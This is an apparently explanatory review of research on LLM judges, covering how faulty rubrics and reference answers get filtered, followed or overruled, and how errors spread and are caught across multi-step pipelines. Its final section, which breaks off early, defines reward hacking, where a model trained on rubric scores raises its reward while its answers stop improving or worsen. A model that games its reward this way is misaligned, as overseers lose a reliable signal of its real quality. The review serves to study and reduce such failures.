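Suppose 10 of 100 pairs have the wrong label, and the filter keeps 80% of the rubrics for correct labels and 60% of those for wrong ones. It keeps

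0.80 × 90 = 72 rubrics with correct labels and 0.60 × 10 = 6 with wrong labels.

The filter removes 4 rubrics with wrong labels and 18 with correct ones. Of the 78 that remain, 6 (7.7%) have a wrong label, compared with 10% at the start. To get that share below 1%, the filter would have to reject about 93% of the rubrics with wrong labels.

The filter can make the data worse. If the judge favours lists as the labeller does, and the filter keeps 90% of the rubrics for wrong labels, the share of such rubrics in the data rises to 11.1%. The filter may also remove good rubrics for difficult pairs, such as those where the better response is a refusal, because the judge still picks the wrong response. C2's test is stricter because a rubric has to increase the model's preference for the correct response, but it also assumes that the label is right.

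A person could avoid this circularity by taking a sample of the pairs and comparing the two responses in each without seeing the label or the rubric. This would give an estimate of how many labels are wrong before and after filtering.

### How much do contrast and filtering help?

Neither OpenRubrics nor CDRRM measured the benefit of the label-consistency filter alone. *OpenRubrics* reports that its trained 8B system averaged 70.1% across its benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics. The 12.4-point gain includes the effects of training, contrast and filtering.

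The evidence for contrast is clearer. *CDRRM* compared three ways of using Qwen3-8B as a judge.

| Rubric | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Written without a separate comparison | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Written after comparing the responses | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

The difference is largest on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can notice small errors and ignore style. In one example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One response is a complete sentence, and the other is a long report that breaks off partway through its last section. Without a rubric, the judge prefers the report. With CDRRM's rubric, which rules out answers that are "cut off mid-sentence", the judge picks the complete response.

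It would be odd to write that criterion without having seen the report. CDRRM's rubric writer reads both responses before writing the criteria, so it has already done much of the judging by then. The judge may also miss the broken ending if the rubric writer does.

Rubrics built by contrasting responses can still include criteria that aren't useful. *CDRRM* examined existing datasets in which most rubrics had at least seven criteria. Removing a few criteria at random and retraining the judge lowered its accuracy by at most 0.42 points, which suggests that many criteria overlapped or were unnecessary.

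*QUBRIC* measured how contrast affected the model trained with the rubrics. On difficult prompts, the model scored 76.5 with rubrics based on the gap between two responses and 71.1 with rubrics based on the teacher's response alone. It also tested a different kind of filter, which keeps a question and its rubric only if the untrained model passes between 20% and 50% of the time. Without this filter, the score fell to 69.7. The filter would reject an impossible rubric like the one about testosterone, but could miss a single false criterion among several sensible ones.

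### Testing a criterion with two pairs

A harmful criterion is often easier to spot from its effect on an answer than from its wording. Yang and colleagues tested this with good rubrics to which a model had added "plausible but harmful" criteria. Two models had to identify the good version, either by reading both rubrics or by comparing responses that followed them.

| Model and what it compared | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
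|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rubrics | 72% | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, responses | 84% | 91% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rubrics | 36% | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, responses | 77% | 76% | 65% |

When Gemini read the health rubrics, it identified the sound one only 15% of the time. The extra criterion may have made the harmful version look more thorough. Comparing responses works far better, but it is still wrong 9% to 35% of the time, so it would miss some harmful criteria.

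A single pair of responses can make an unnecessary criterion look useful. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is to check the options in at least two separate steps. A response that meets it factorises 21 and 27, then shows that 29 is prime. Editing out those steps leaves only "Answer: (C)", and the judge prefers the full explanation. The edited response is worse because it has no explanation, rather than because it uses fewer than two steps.

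Yang and colleagues therefore create a second pair in the opposite direction. A model writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion. For example, the answer might point out that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. The model then edits this answer to meet the criterion by using two steps. The judge rates both versions equally good, so the method rejects the criterion. A criterion enters the rubric only if it improves the answer in both pairs.

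The researchers measured the effect on nine sets of test questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them.

| How the method chose criteria | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One draft, no selection | 71.1% |
| Repeated revision, comparing the text of rubrics | 74.3% |
| Repeated revision, first pair only | 76.1% |
| Repeated revision, second pair only | 77.3% |
| Repeated revision, both pairs | 79.2% |

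Synthetic pairs added about five points over comparing rubrics by their text. Compared with a single draft, the full method raised accuracy from 62.1% to 89.6% on JudgeBench's reasoning questions, but only from 67.1% to 68.5% on its coding questions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be unable to tell which of two complex programs is better, and suggest running the code.

Some of the gain in reasoning may come from putting the answer in the rubric. In the prime number example, the existing rubric already includes "Select (C) 29". If DeepSeek can solve a problem that GPT-4.1-mini can't, such a criterion gives the weaker model the solution. But if DeepSeek gets the answer wrong, the rubric will reject every correct response. When GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics instead, the full method raised accuracy on JudgeBench by only about three points.

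### Reusing a failed answer safely

Some rejected answers are good answers to a slightly different request. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for exactly two bullet points that gets an otherwise correct answer with three. That answer should lose to a version with two, but it would win if the user had asked for three. The paper's method keeps the original pair and adds a second with a new request that reverses the label. A model that trains on both has to consider the request instead of learning that one kind of answer is always bad.

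Without the reversed pairs, the model learned to rank the rejected answers lower, even for most requests that they suited. The test used 146 new requests, each designed to suit an answer that had failed an earlier request. A model trained only on ordinary pairs ranked the suitable answer higher in 6.8% of cases. Adding the reversed pairs raised this to 62.3%, and the model still ranked the original pairs correctly. Adding the same number of duplicate ordinary pairs made no difference.

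The method has to avoid the bleach problem, because it turns rejected answers into preferred ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro first summarises what the failed answer achieves. It excludes answers that are unsafe, incoherent or incomplete, and any with hallucinations or factual, mathematical or logical errors. Next, it writes a request that the remaining answer would satisfy. A separate call to Gemini then checks that:

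- the new request makes sense on its own
- the failed answer is truthful, safe and coherent, and fully satisfies the request
- the corrected answer is clearly worse for this request
- the request doesn't simply ask the model to copy the failed answer.

Of 2,428 answers that met at least half of their original constraints, 316 became candidates for reversal, and 282 of those passed the final check. Wang and colleagues discarded doubtful cases, which leaves few reversed pairs but should reduce mistakes.

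People also checked 200 reversed pairs that had passed, half made with Gemini and half with Kimi K2.6. Three people judged each pair without knowing which answer had originally failed. The majority agreed with the reversed label in 99% of cases and found that the request gave away the answer in only 0.5%. The request also had to be natural, and the originally failed answer had to satisfy it. 99% of Gemini's pairs met all these criteria but only 67% of Kimi's did, so the quality depends heavily on which model builds the pairs.

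The audit is strong evidence that the labels are right for the new requests, but it gives no error rate for the safety and truthfulness checks, because the reviewers did not have to check whether the answers were safe or true. To measure that rate, the researchers could hide known falsehoods and dangerous advice among the failed answers and count how many are labelled "better".

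## Does a judge follow a faulty artifact or overrule it?

If a faulty artifact passes every check, the judge may still notice the fault and overrule the artifact. But a judge that overrules faulty artifacts may overrule sound ones too. For example, suppose the ombudsman's rubric requires an inspection within 14 days, but 28 days is normal in the judge's training data. The judge might then pass a landlord who took 20 days.

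Overruling helps only if the judge can tell which artifacts are wrong. If 15 of 100 artifacts are faulty and a judge overrules 30 at random, it will typically overrule four or five faulty artifacts and 25 or 26 sound ones.

### Swapping the reference answer

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges depart from an answer key. They asked thirteen judges whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer, after replacing the references with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, a random swap changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and a plausible swap changed it to Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that follows its instructions accepts whichever answer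 matches the reference it was given.

Random swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 27 to 49 points across four sets of questions, and plausible swaps lowered it by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 3 points. The table shows how some of the judges handled random swaps on science questions, which caused the largest drops for most of them.

| Judge | Accepted the false answer that matched the reference | Rejected the true answer that did not match |
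|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

A judge that followed the reference would score 100% in both columns, and one that used only its own knowledge would score 0% in both. GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. The smaller Qwen3 model usually accepted an answer that agreed with either.

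Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as an error, because the judge's instructions make the reference the standard. GPT-5 is the best judge when the reference is right. But if the reference is a generated artifact, it might be false, and GPT-5 is also the judge most likely to pass on the mistake.

Prompting only partly changed GPT-4o's behaviour. An instruction to rely solely on the reference reduced the drop from random swaps by 30% to 40%, and worked examples made little difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved results on plausible swaps but worsened them on random swaps in three of the four sets. The researchers read 50 cases in which this reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had argued from its own knowledge. In one, the reference gave Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* as Bing Russell, and the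 model rejected the matching answer because the enemy is Shere Khan.

Models trained to reason followed references more closely. The thinking version of Qwen3 30B lost at most 14 points on random swaps, while the ordinary version lost up to 49.

### Reversing the rubric

In September 2026, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reported a similar test with criteria. The researchers took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers by Gemma and Llama models. Mistral-7B rewrote one criterion for each conversation to ask for the opposite, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, should have changed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

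These figures are weak evidence that judges overrule rubrics. In most of the failures, the judge marked both the criterion and its intended opposite as "not met" (82.4% of all Gemma pairs and 64.7% of Llama pairs). Both verdicts can be right if the rewrite is not an exact opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "recommends 12.5 mg" and "recommends a dose other than 12.5 mg".

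The judge was also a small model from 2024 that had trouble with ordinary criteria. In a companion test, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet a criterion and another to violate it. The judge told them apart in 37.7% of 493 pairs and reversed them in 17.8%. Coin flips would give 25% for each. A judge this weak may keep its verdict because it can't apply either version of the criterion.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested newer judges with a milder change. They kept the meaning of each level but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5. On one set of summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose the same level 90.1% of the time when it repeated the normal scale, but only 65.2% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the reversal lowered agreement by more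 than the researchers' threshold of two points compared with repeating the normal scale, so even good judges don't rely entirely on a rubric's wording.

Judges also add rules that a rubric doesn't contain. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) covers pairs in which each response meets a criterion that the other fails. In one test, the instructions let judges pick a response only if it was at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. In all 577 consistent choices that broke this rule, the judges picked the response that met more criteria, much as a judge in RubricBench did with the NFL screenplay.

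### Judges that answer the question first

When no reference is available, a judge can write one by answering the question itself. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this with 11 models. They measured how closely a judge's success at marking (J) tracked its success at answering the same questions (G), after allowing for whether the answer it marked was correct (A):

r = (r_GJ − r_GA r_JA) / √[(1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)].

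Each r on the right is the ordinary correlation between two of the three variables. The adjustment matters because most of the judges tended to give the verdict "correct", so they did well on correct answers even when they didn't know the subject.

On MMLU Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions, this correlation was 0.13 to 0.29 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 0.41 to 0.59 with self-written references. Verdict quality therefore depended much more on whether the judge's own answer was right when it wrote a reference. A judge whose answer is wrong may reject a correct response for failing to match it. Self-written references worked better than ordinary reasoning only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly, and Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ for other tasks.

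An intermediate artifact that the judge wrote itself agrees with the answer it would give anyway. Lee and colleagues tested this case too, by replacing the original reference with whatever wrong answer the judge had given. The judges followed the replacement almost as accurately as they had followed the original, so a judge is probably least likely to overrule its own mistakes.

### What the judge can see

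*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system found three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

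Researchers at the company Hosho tested three judges on 1,100 claims. The judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7%, not far above chance, when they saw only the claim, and 77.5% to 79.5% when they also saw the source document. The worst judge with the document did far better than the best judge without it, even though the most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

Adding a correct artifact can undo much of this benefit. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in news summaries, with or without the article and a human-written reference summary.

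| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5% | 54.4% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 55.2% | 53.5% | 85% |
| Article | 76.9% | 73.9% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 61.8% | 57.9% | 70% |

The reference removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. A reference is only one of many possible good summaries, and the judge seems to have treated accurate sentences as errors when the reference didn't include them. Comparing two short texts may also be easier than searching a long article, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

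The result held in two repeat runs, but it comes from one judge and one dataset. Only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers tested met the standard they had set in advance, though both predictions about reference summaries did.

A reference did help on questions with a single correct answer. Replacing the background text with the reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 85.2% to 91.9%. Some of this gain is automatic, because a correct answer will repeat the reference. On the same questions, the judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and answer without a source, compared with 20% when it saw only the answer. Seeing the question may have led the judge to produce its own answer and grade against that, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

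Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested newer judges with an incomplete artifact. The judges had to notice when an answer cited an internet standard that a later one had replaced. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with any explicit statement of the replacement removed. In some runs they also saw a line from the artifact, a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of its entries, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force.

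| Judge | Faults caught from the texts alone | Faults caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges approved most of the missed answers without comment. When the researchers added an option to report a conflict between the record and the evidence, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, but the other judges rarely or never did. Changing the record's wording to the true statement "no replacement recorded" did not help. Calling the record an unverified note, or warning that it was incomplete, led every judge except Gemma to catch most of the faults it had stopped catching. However, these changes also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

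The judges reasonably gave the record some weight, because they could only infer a replacement from how similar the two documents looked. But a judge that defers to the record will miss anything the record omits. A pipeline could instead use ordinary software to look up each citation in the record and separately ask a judge that has only the texts. Gemini would have caught 23 of these 24 faults this way, with some false alarms.

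### Would a second judge catch the error?

When the criterion is sound, judges who agree are usually right. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can tell if a response meets a single criterion that people had written or checked. On 506 difficult cases with human labels, four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but the majority was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. Two more models then read the judges' reasons, and when those two agreed, their verdicts were right 85.4% of the time.

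Scores on the benchmark's hard subset ranged from 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.8% for o3. o3's score is probably too high, because o3 helped set the labels. On a mixed sample, GPT-4.1 scored 63.4% when it marked a whole checklist at once without giving reasons, and 82.2% when it marked one criterion at a time and gave its reasons first.

None of this tests whether the criterion is right, and judges can agree perfectly when they apply a bad one, such as the 916 ng/dL requirement.

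Judges of different designs also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two "decision models" that give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. For each decision model, they took the 84 graded items on which it was most confidently wrong. Three LLM judges repeated Jev's error 96.0% of the time and the Decider's 86.5% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been about 50% and 48%.

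More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% and 79.8% of the errors. Sending a decision model's uncertain cases to one of the cheaper LLM judges raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight. Combining several judges' verdicts did not reliably raise accuracy either.

Some of these errors are open to dispute, because an "error" here is a difference from the human rating, and people disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 items in Jev's set that had several ratings. Others may have occurred because the shared rubric omits conventions that the human raters followed. On essays by English learners, people gave one of the top two levels 36.3% of the time, but Jev and the LLM judges did so at most 4.2% of the time. However, the Decider was given the same criteria and came much closer to the human ratings,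 so missing conventions can't be the only cause.

A second judge is therefore more likely to help if it has different evidence, such as the tenant's own letters, than if it is a better model with the same summary.

### When judges obey and when they overrule

The table brings together the conditions in these experiments. The last row comes from Shah and colleagues and the rest from Lee and colleagues.

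| Condition | Judges mostly followed the artifact | Judges overruled it more often |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own knowledge | It agreed with the artifact, or the fact changes quickly | It contradicted the artifact on a stable fact |
| The error | Plausible | Absurd |
| The judge | GPT-5 and the larger Qwen3 thinking model | GPT-4o and most models not trained to reason |
| The artifact's label | An official record | An unverified note, or a record with a warning about gaps |

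Judges seem to rarely overrule a reference outright when nobody has planted a conflict. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that found one error, in which the judge ignored the reference and accepted an answer that was correct under another reading of an ambiguous question. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean legal questions, the more common problem was that the judge followed the reference too strictly. It tended to mark answers wrong for being more specific than a brief official answer, although people accepted them.

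Errors in generated summaries often meet the conditions under which a judge follows a faulty artifact. A wrong inspection date, for example, is plausible, the judge knows nothing about the tenant's case that would contradict it, and summaries rarely carry a warning. A faulty rubric is more likely to conflict with the judge's own standards, but perhaps not if the judge model also wrote the rubric.

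## Do errors grow over several steps, and where are they best caught?

A judge that follows a faulty artifact passes the error on, and in a longer pipeline several more steps may build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a report on Boeing's finances. The first model gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. A second model calculates from this that costs rose 8.3% in a year. A third writes that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. A fourth checks the report for consistency, without access to the accounts, and approves it.

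The false figure of $71.2 billion is still in the final report, and its effect has grown. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so by the example's own figures, costs fell by 4%. An error of 13% in one number has turned a fall in costs into a rise and led to an explanation for a rise that didn't happen.

The error also becomes harder to detect. Anyone with the accounts can check the original figure in seconds, but to check the sentence about cost headwinds they would need to redo the calculation with both years' costs. If a later draft leaves out the incorrect $71.2 billion figure, the conclusion drawn from it remains.

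### 346 planted errors

Singh and Pawar built a pipeline like this one, with GPT-4o-mini in all four roles, and ran it on 140 questions about companies' financial filings. After the first step, a program changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in total. It raised or lowered dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. Two detectors then checked the output of every step. One was GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, and the other was a program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

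| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by number matching | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came before the review, when the models turned figures into calculations and calculations into prose. A stronger judge, Qwen3.5 397B, did better on the extracted figures, finding 87.0% of the errors, also without seeing the filings, but Singh and Pawar did not test it on the later outputs. They give no false-alarm rate for any of these judges.

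Neither detector found 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final report. The paper describes these errors as surviving undetected, but a later model may have dropped some of them, and the percentages are shares of all errors, including any dropped ones. In a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% of the planted numbers were missing from the final report when no checks were run. Part of the fall in detection may therefore come from errors that were no longer in the report.

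### Checks at each handoff

In the Gemini experiment, Singh and Pawar tested quality gates, checks that an output must pass before the next step may use it. After each handoff, a program checked the numbers against reference values and attached corrections for the next model. They compared this setup with having no checks and with a single check of the final report.

| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
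|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify", but their final check could only flag errors, because no later step could correct them. It could not lower the survival rate, so the 2.3-point difference from having no checks is presumably chance. The gates had a much larger benefit because they combined checking earlier with acting on the result. A fairer test would send a flagged final report back for correction. This could remove many errors, since number matching still found 67.1% of them in the final reports of the first experiment.

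The three gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. Singh and Pawar treat these figures as the probabilities that an error escapes each gate, and multiply them:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

This predicts that 10.6% of errors will survive in the pipeline with gates, but the measured figure was 16.2%. The 23.7% figure comes from a pipeline without gates and counts the errors that two detectors missed, so the prediction is not an estimate of it.

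The multiplication is also flawed because all three percentages are shares of the original 346 errors, not of the errors that earlier gates had missed. The first gate caught 261 errors and missed 85. According to the formula, the later gates should have caught about 48 of those 85, but they caught only about five. They mostly flagged errors that the first gate had already flagged. Only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text by the last handoff, so the 89.3% doesn't show that errors are almost impossible to find by then.

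Singh and Pawar recommend investing in the first gate before the others. It caught nearly every error that any gate caught, but they never ran the pipeline with that gate alone. After the first gate, 70.2% of the planted errors remained in the next model's output, compared with 92.2% without gates. After the second, 24.6% remained, compared with 65.9% without gates. The corrections may have depended on the repeated warnings.

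In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, it also removed the wrong number without supplying the correct one, which probably explains the lower consistency score. Only one of the 266 flags was a false alarm, but the gates had reference values to compare with. A gate that has to find the right figure in forty pages of letters will make more mistakes.

### When extra models reduce errors

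*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that adding models to a chain can reduce hallucination. In 500 runs, two or three models took turns answering a question on one of ten topics, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each model saw the question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into claims and scored them from 0 to 1 for hallucination, combining similarity to reference facts with an LLM's judgement.

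In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, scored separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Changes to individual claims may explain both declines. From one answer to the next, the models corrected 35.2% of the claims and made 19.4% less wrong, but they also deleted 11.4%, spoiled 3.8% that had been correct, and made 7.3% worse.

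The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The improvement could therefore come from a difference between GPT-5.3 and Llama rather than from the extra steps.

A separate comparison of model orders helps to distinguish the effect of seeing earlier answers from the effect of which model comes last. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final hallucination score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two models. It averaged 0.418 when it came first, so seeing earlier answers does seem to help. With Llama last, the score was lower still, at 0.263 or 0.271. Accuracy was about 0.79 whether GPT-5.3 came first or last, so the apparent loss of accuracy may come mostly from ending with Llama.

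### Why the two studies differ

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the share of planted errors still in the text also fell in Singh and Pawar's pipeline without checks, from 96.8% to 60.7%. Their main concern is that the remaining errors become harder to find.

Later models also had a better chance of correcting mistakes in some tasks than in others. A model that learned how photosynthesis works during training can use that knowledge to correct an earlier answer. It is much less likely to know a company's exact costs in a particular year, and the second model in the financial pipeline had instructions to use only the first model's output.

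Tests that use planted errors can overstate or understate how well later models catch and correct natural ones. A number changed by a program may clash with other numbers in the text, which makes it easier to spot than a natural mistake. Natural mistakes can also be harder to correct if the next model would have made the same one. But planted errors can be harder to catch when they are random changes to obscure figures, because later models have no clue that the figure is wrong, whereas natural mistakes are often about facts that a better model knows. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe runs with planted errors but do not report separate results for them, so the two kinds of error can't be compared directly.

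The studies also measure errors differently. Singh and Pawar follow particular numbers, while Jamshidi and colleagues average over all the claims in an answer. Suppose an answer has five claims, two of them false. If the next model keeps all five and adds five true ones, the share of false claims falls from 40% to 20%, although both errors remain.

Case files are more like the financial reports. The date the tenant first reported her leak isn't in any model's training data, so a later model is unlikely to correct a wrong date unless it is given her letter.

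### Which steps make a change larger?

Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, measure how a change in one step affects the next by comparing pairs of runs. For step i and a later step j, the sensitivity is

σ = average of (dⱼ / dᵢ),

where dᵢ and dⱼ are how much the outputs of the two steps differ between runs. A value above 1 means that the change tends to grow, and a value below 1 means that it tends to shrink.

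QUIVER tested two commercial systems and a public question-answering pipeline that searches twice before it answers. In the public pipeline, a change in the first search query led on average to a change 3.2 times as large in the second query. A change in the second set of search results led to a change only 0.28 times as large in the answer. Errors in this pipeline may therefore spread mostly in the early steps. However, QUIVER measures differences between runs rather than mistakes, so a large change could also be a correction.

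The average can hide rare but large effects. In one of the commercial systems, the sensitivity between rewriting a query and retrieving documents averaged 1.13, but the median was 0.65. Most changes shrank, while a few grew a lot, often because one different word brought up different documents. Similarly, under the fourteen-day criterion in the housing example, a summary that gives eight days when the true gap is five wouldn't change the verdict, but one that gives thirteen when the true gap is fifteen would pass a landlord who should fail. A check is most useful just before a step like this, where a small error can change the result.

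### Tracing a claim back to its origin

When a check finds a false claim in the final text, it helps to know which step produced it. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, present a method for this that needs a record of every intermediate text and of which texts went into which. It works backwards:

1. A model splits the final text into separate claims.
2. For each claim, it searches the texts that the last step used and picks out the relevant sentences by number. A program discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model cannot invent a quotation.
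3. The model decides whether this evidence fully supports the claim.
4. If it does, the search moves back to the inputs of the texts that supplied the evidence. If it doesn't, the search moves back to the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
5. The search ends when it reaches the original sources, runs out of texts to check, or fails to find full support a set number of times in a row.

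If VeriTrail finds the claim unsupported, it looks for the earliest point in the pipeline where the claim still had full support. The error likely originated in the texts that supplied the evidence there. If no intermediate text supported the claim, the final step probably introduced it.

Suppose a model takes notes on each document in the tenant's file, combines the notes into a summary, and writes a decision from the summary. According to the decision, the landlord inspected within eight days. The summary supports this, but the notes and the tenant's letter contradict it, since both date the first report to 12 March. The model therefore introduced the error when it wrote the summary, so an engineer should examine that step rather than the prompt for the decision.

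Microsoft's blog post on VeriTrail gives an example of an error from the final step. An answer based on news articles claimed that problems with repairing electric car batteries were contributing to weak car sales in China. One intermediate text said that such problems "may also contribute" to weak sales, and another said that they influenced the Chinese market for electric cars. Neither made the full claim, so VeriTrail traced the error to the final answer.

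Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. The table compares two settings of VeriTrail with a simpler method that retrieves the 15 most similar source passages and judges the claim from those. All three used GPT-4o. Each cell gives the result for books, then news.

| Method | Unsupported claims caught | Flags that were correct | Cost per claim |
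|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one failed check | 86.5%, 89.8% | 44.1%, 55.1% | $0.90, $1.22 |
| VeriTrail, stops after three in a row | 70.8%, 55.9% | 75.6%, 84.5% | $1.20, $2.12 |
| Retrieval from the source only | 69.8%, 57.5% | 39.6%, 66.4% | $0.12, $0.04 |

On the books, the stricter version of VeriTrail caught about as many unsupported claims as retrieval did, with far fewer false alarms. On the news articles, the advantage was smaller, and each claim cost about 50 times as much to check. Using a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cut VeriTrail's cost to between 9 and 14 cents per claim, compared with $1.65 to $2.41 for human checking, and VeriTrail still beat the alternatives at detection.

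People labelled only whether the sources supported each final claim, so these results don't show how often VeriTrail identifies the right step. The method also starts from claims in the final text, so it cannot trace information that an early summary left out.

### Every step, the first steps or only the end?

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) tested checks at every step of a five-step question-answering system. The checker, CHARM, compares each output with the retrieved evidence and looks for sudden changes in meaning or confidence. It detected 89.4% of 1,500 planted errors, on average at about the second step, and raised false alarms on 5.3% of sound runs. Checking only the final answer detected 24.3% of the errors and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound runs.

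As in Singh and Pawar's experiment, the conditions differed in more than timing. The final check used SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between repeated answers and does not use the evidence, so we can learn little from the comparison about how well a final check against the source would work.

Mishra also ran CHARM on 50 wrong answers that the system had produced without planted errors. CHARM flagged 38. In the other 12, the error arose in the final step, so no check of earlier outputs could have caught it.

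The table compares the three options. The costs come from different systems, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Where to check | Measured cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At every handoff | 0.9 seconds in total for Singh and Pawar's three gates, about 0.2 seconds per step for CHARM | False alarms can add up, and corrections can leave gaps |
| Only after the first steps | Not measured separately | Misses errors that arise later |
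| Only at the end | 0.45 seconds for SelfCheckGPT, from 6 cents per claim for VeriTrail with the cheapest model tested | Errors are harder to find, and correcting them may mean repeating earlier steps |

The delays are small compared with the time the models take to write, but false alarms may be a bigger problem. If each check independently stops 5% of sound runs by mistake, four checks will stop 18.5% of them. Late corrections also take a lot of computation. When CHARM found an error near the end, returning to the last sound step and rerunning the rest took 1.8 times the computation, while searching again after an early error added about a third of a second.

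Early checks make the most sense for artifacts that many later steps use. If a judge applies one rubric to 10,000 responses, an error in the rubric can affect every score, and reviewing the rubric once beforehand could prevent this. The same is true of a summary used to answer every criterion.

No study here compares checking early, checking at the end and doing both, with the same tools and the same power to make corrections in each case. Until one does, the safest approach is probably to check important facts against the source before any model calculates or draws conclusions from them, and then to check the final text against the source. In the housing case, a caseworker would confirm the date of the first report before a model counts the days, and compare the finished decision with the file before signing it.

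## What happens when the resulting judgements train another model?

A faulty rubric gives a model the wrong score, and if the scores also train the model, the fault can change how it writes. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times and a judge scores each answer against the rubric. The training software uses the scores as rewards, adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model, so each round tends to produce more of whatever the rubric favours. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward keeps rising but the answers stop improving or get worse.

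### How a one-point criterion becomes a habit

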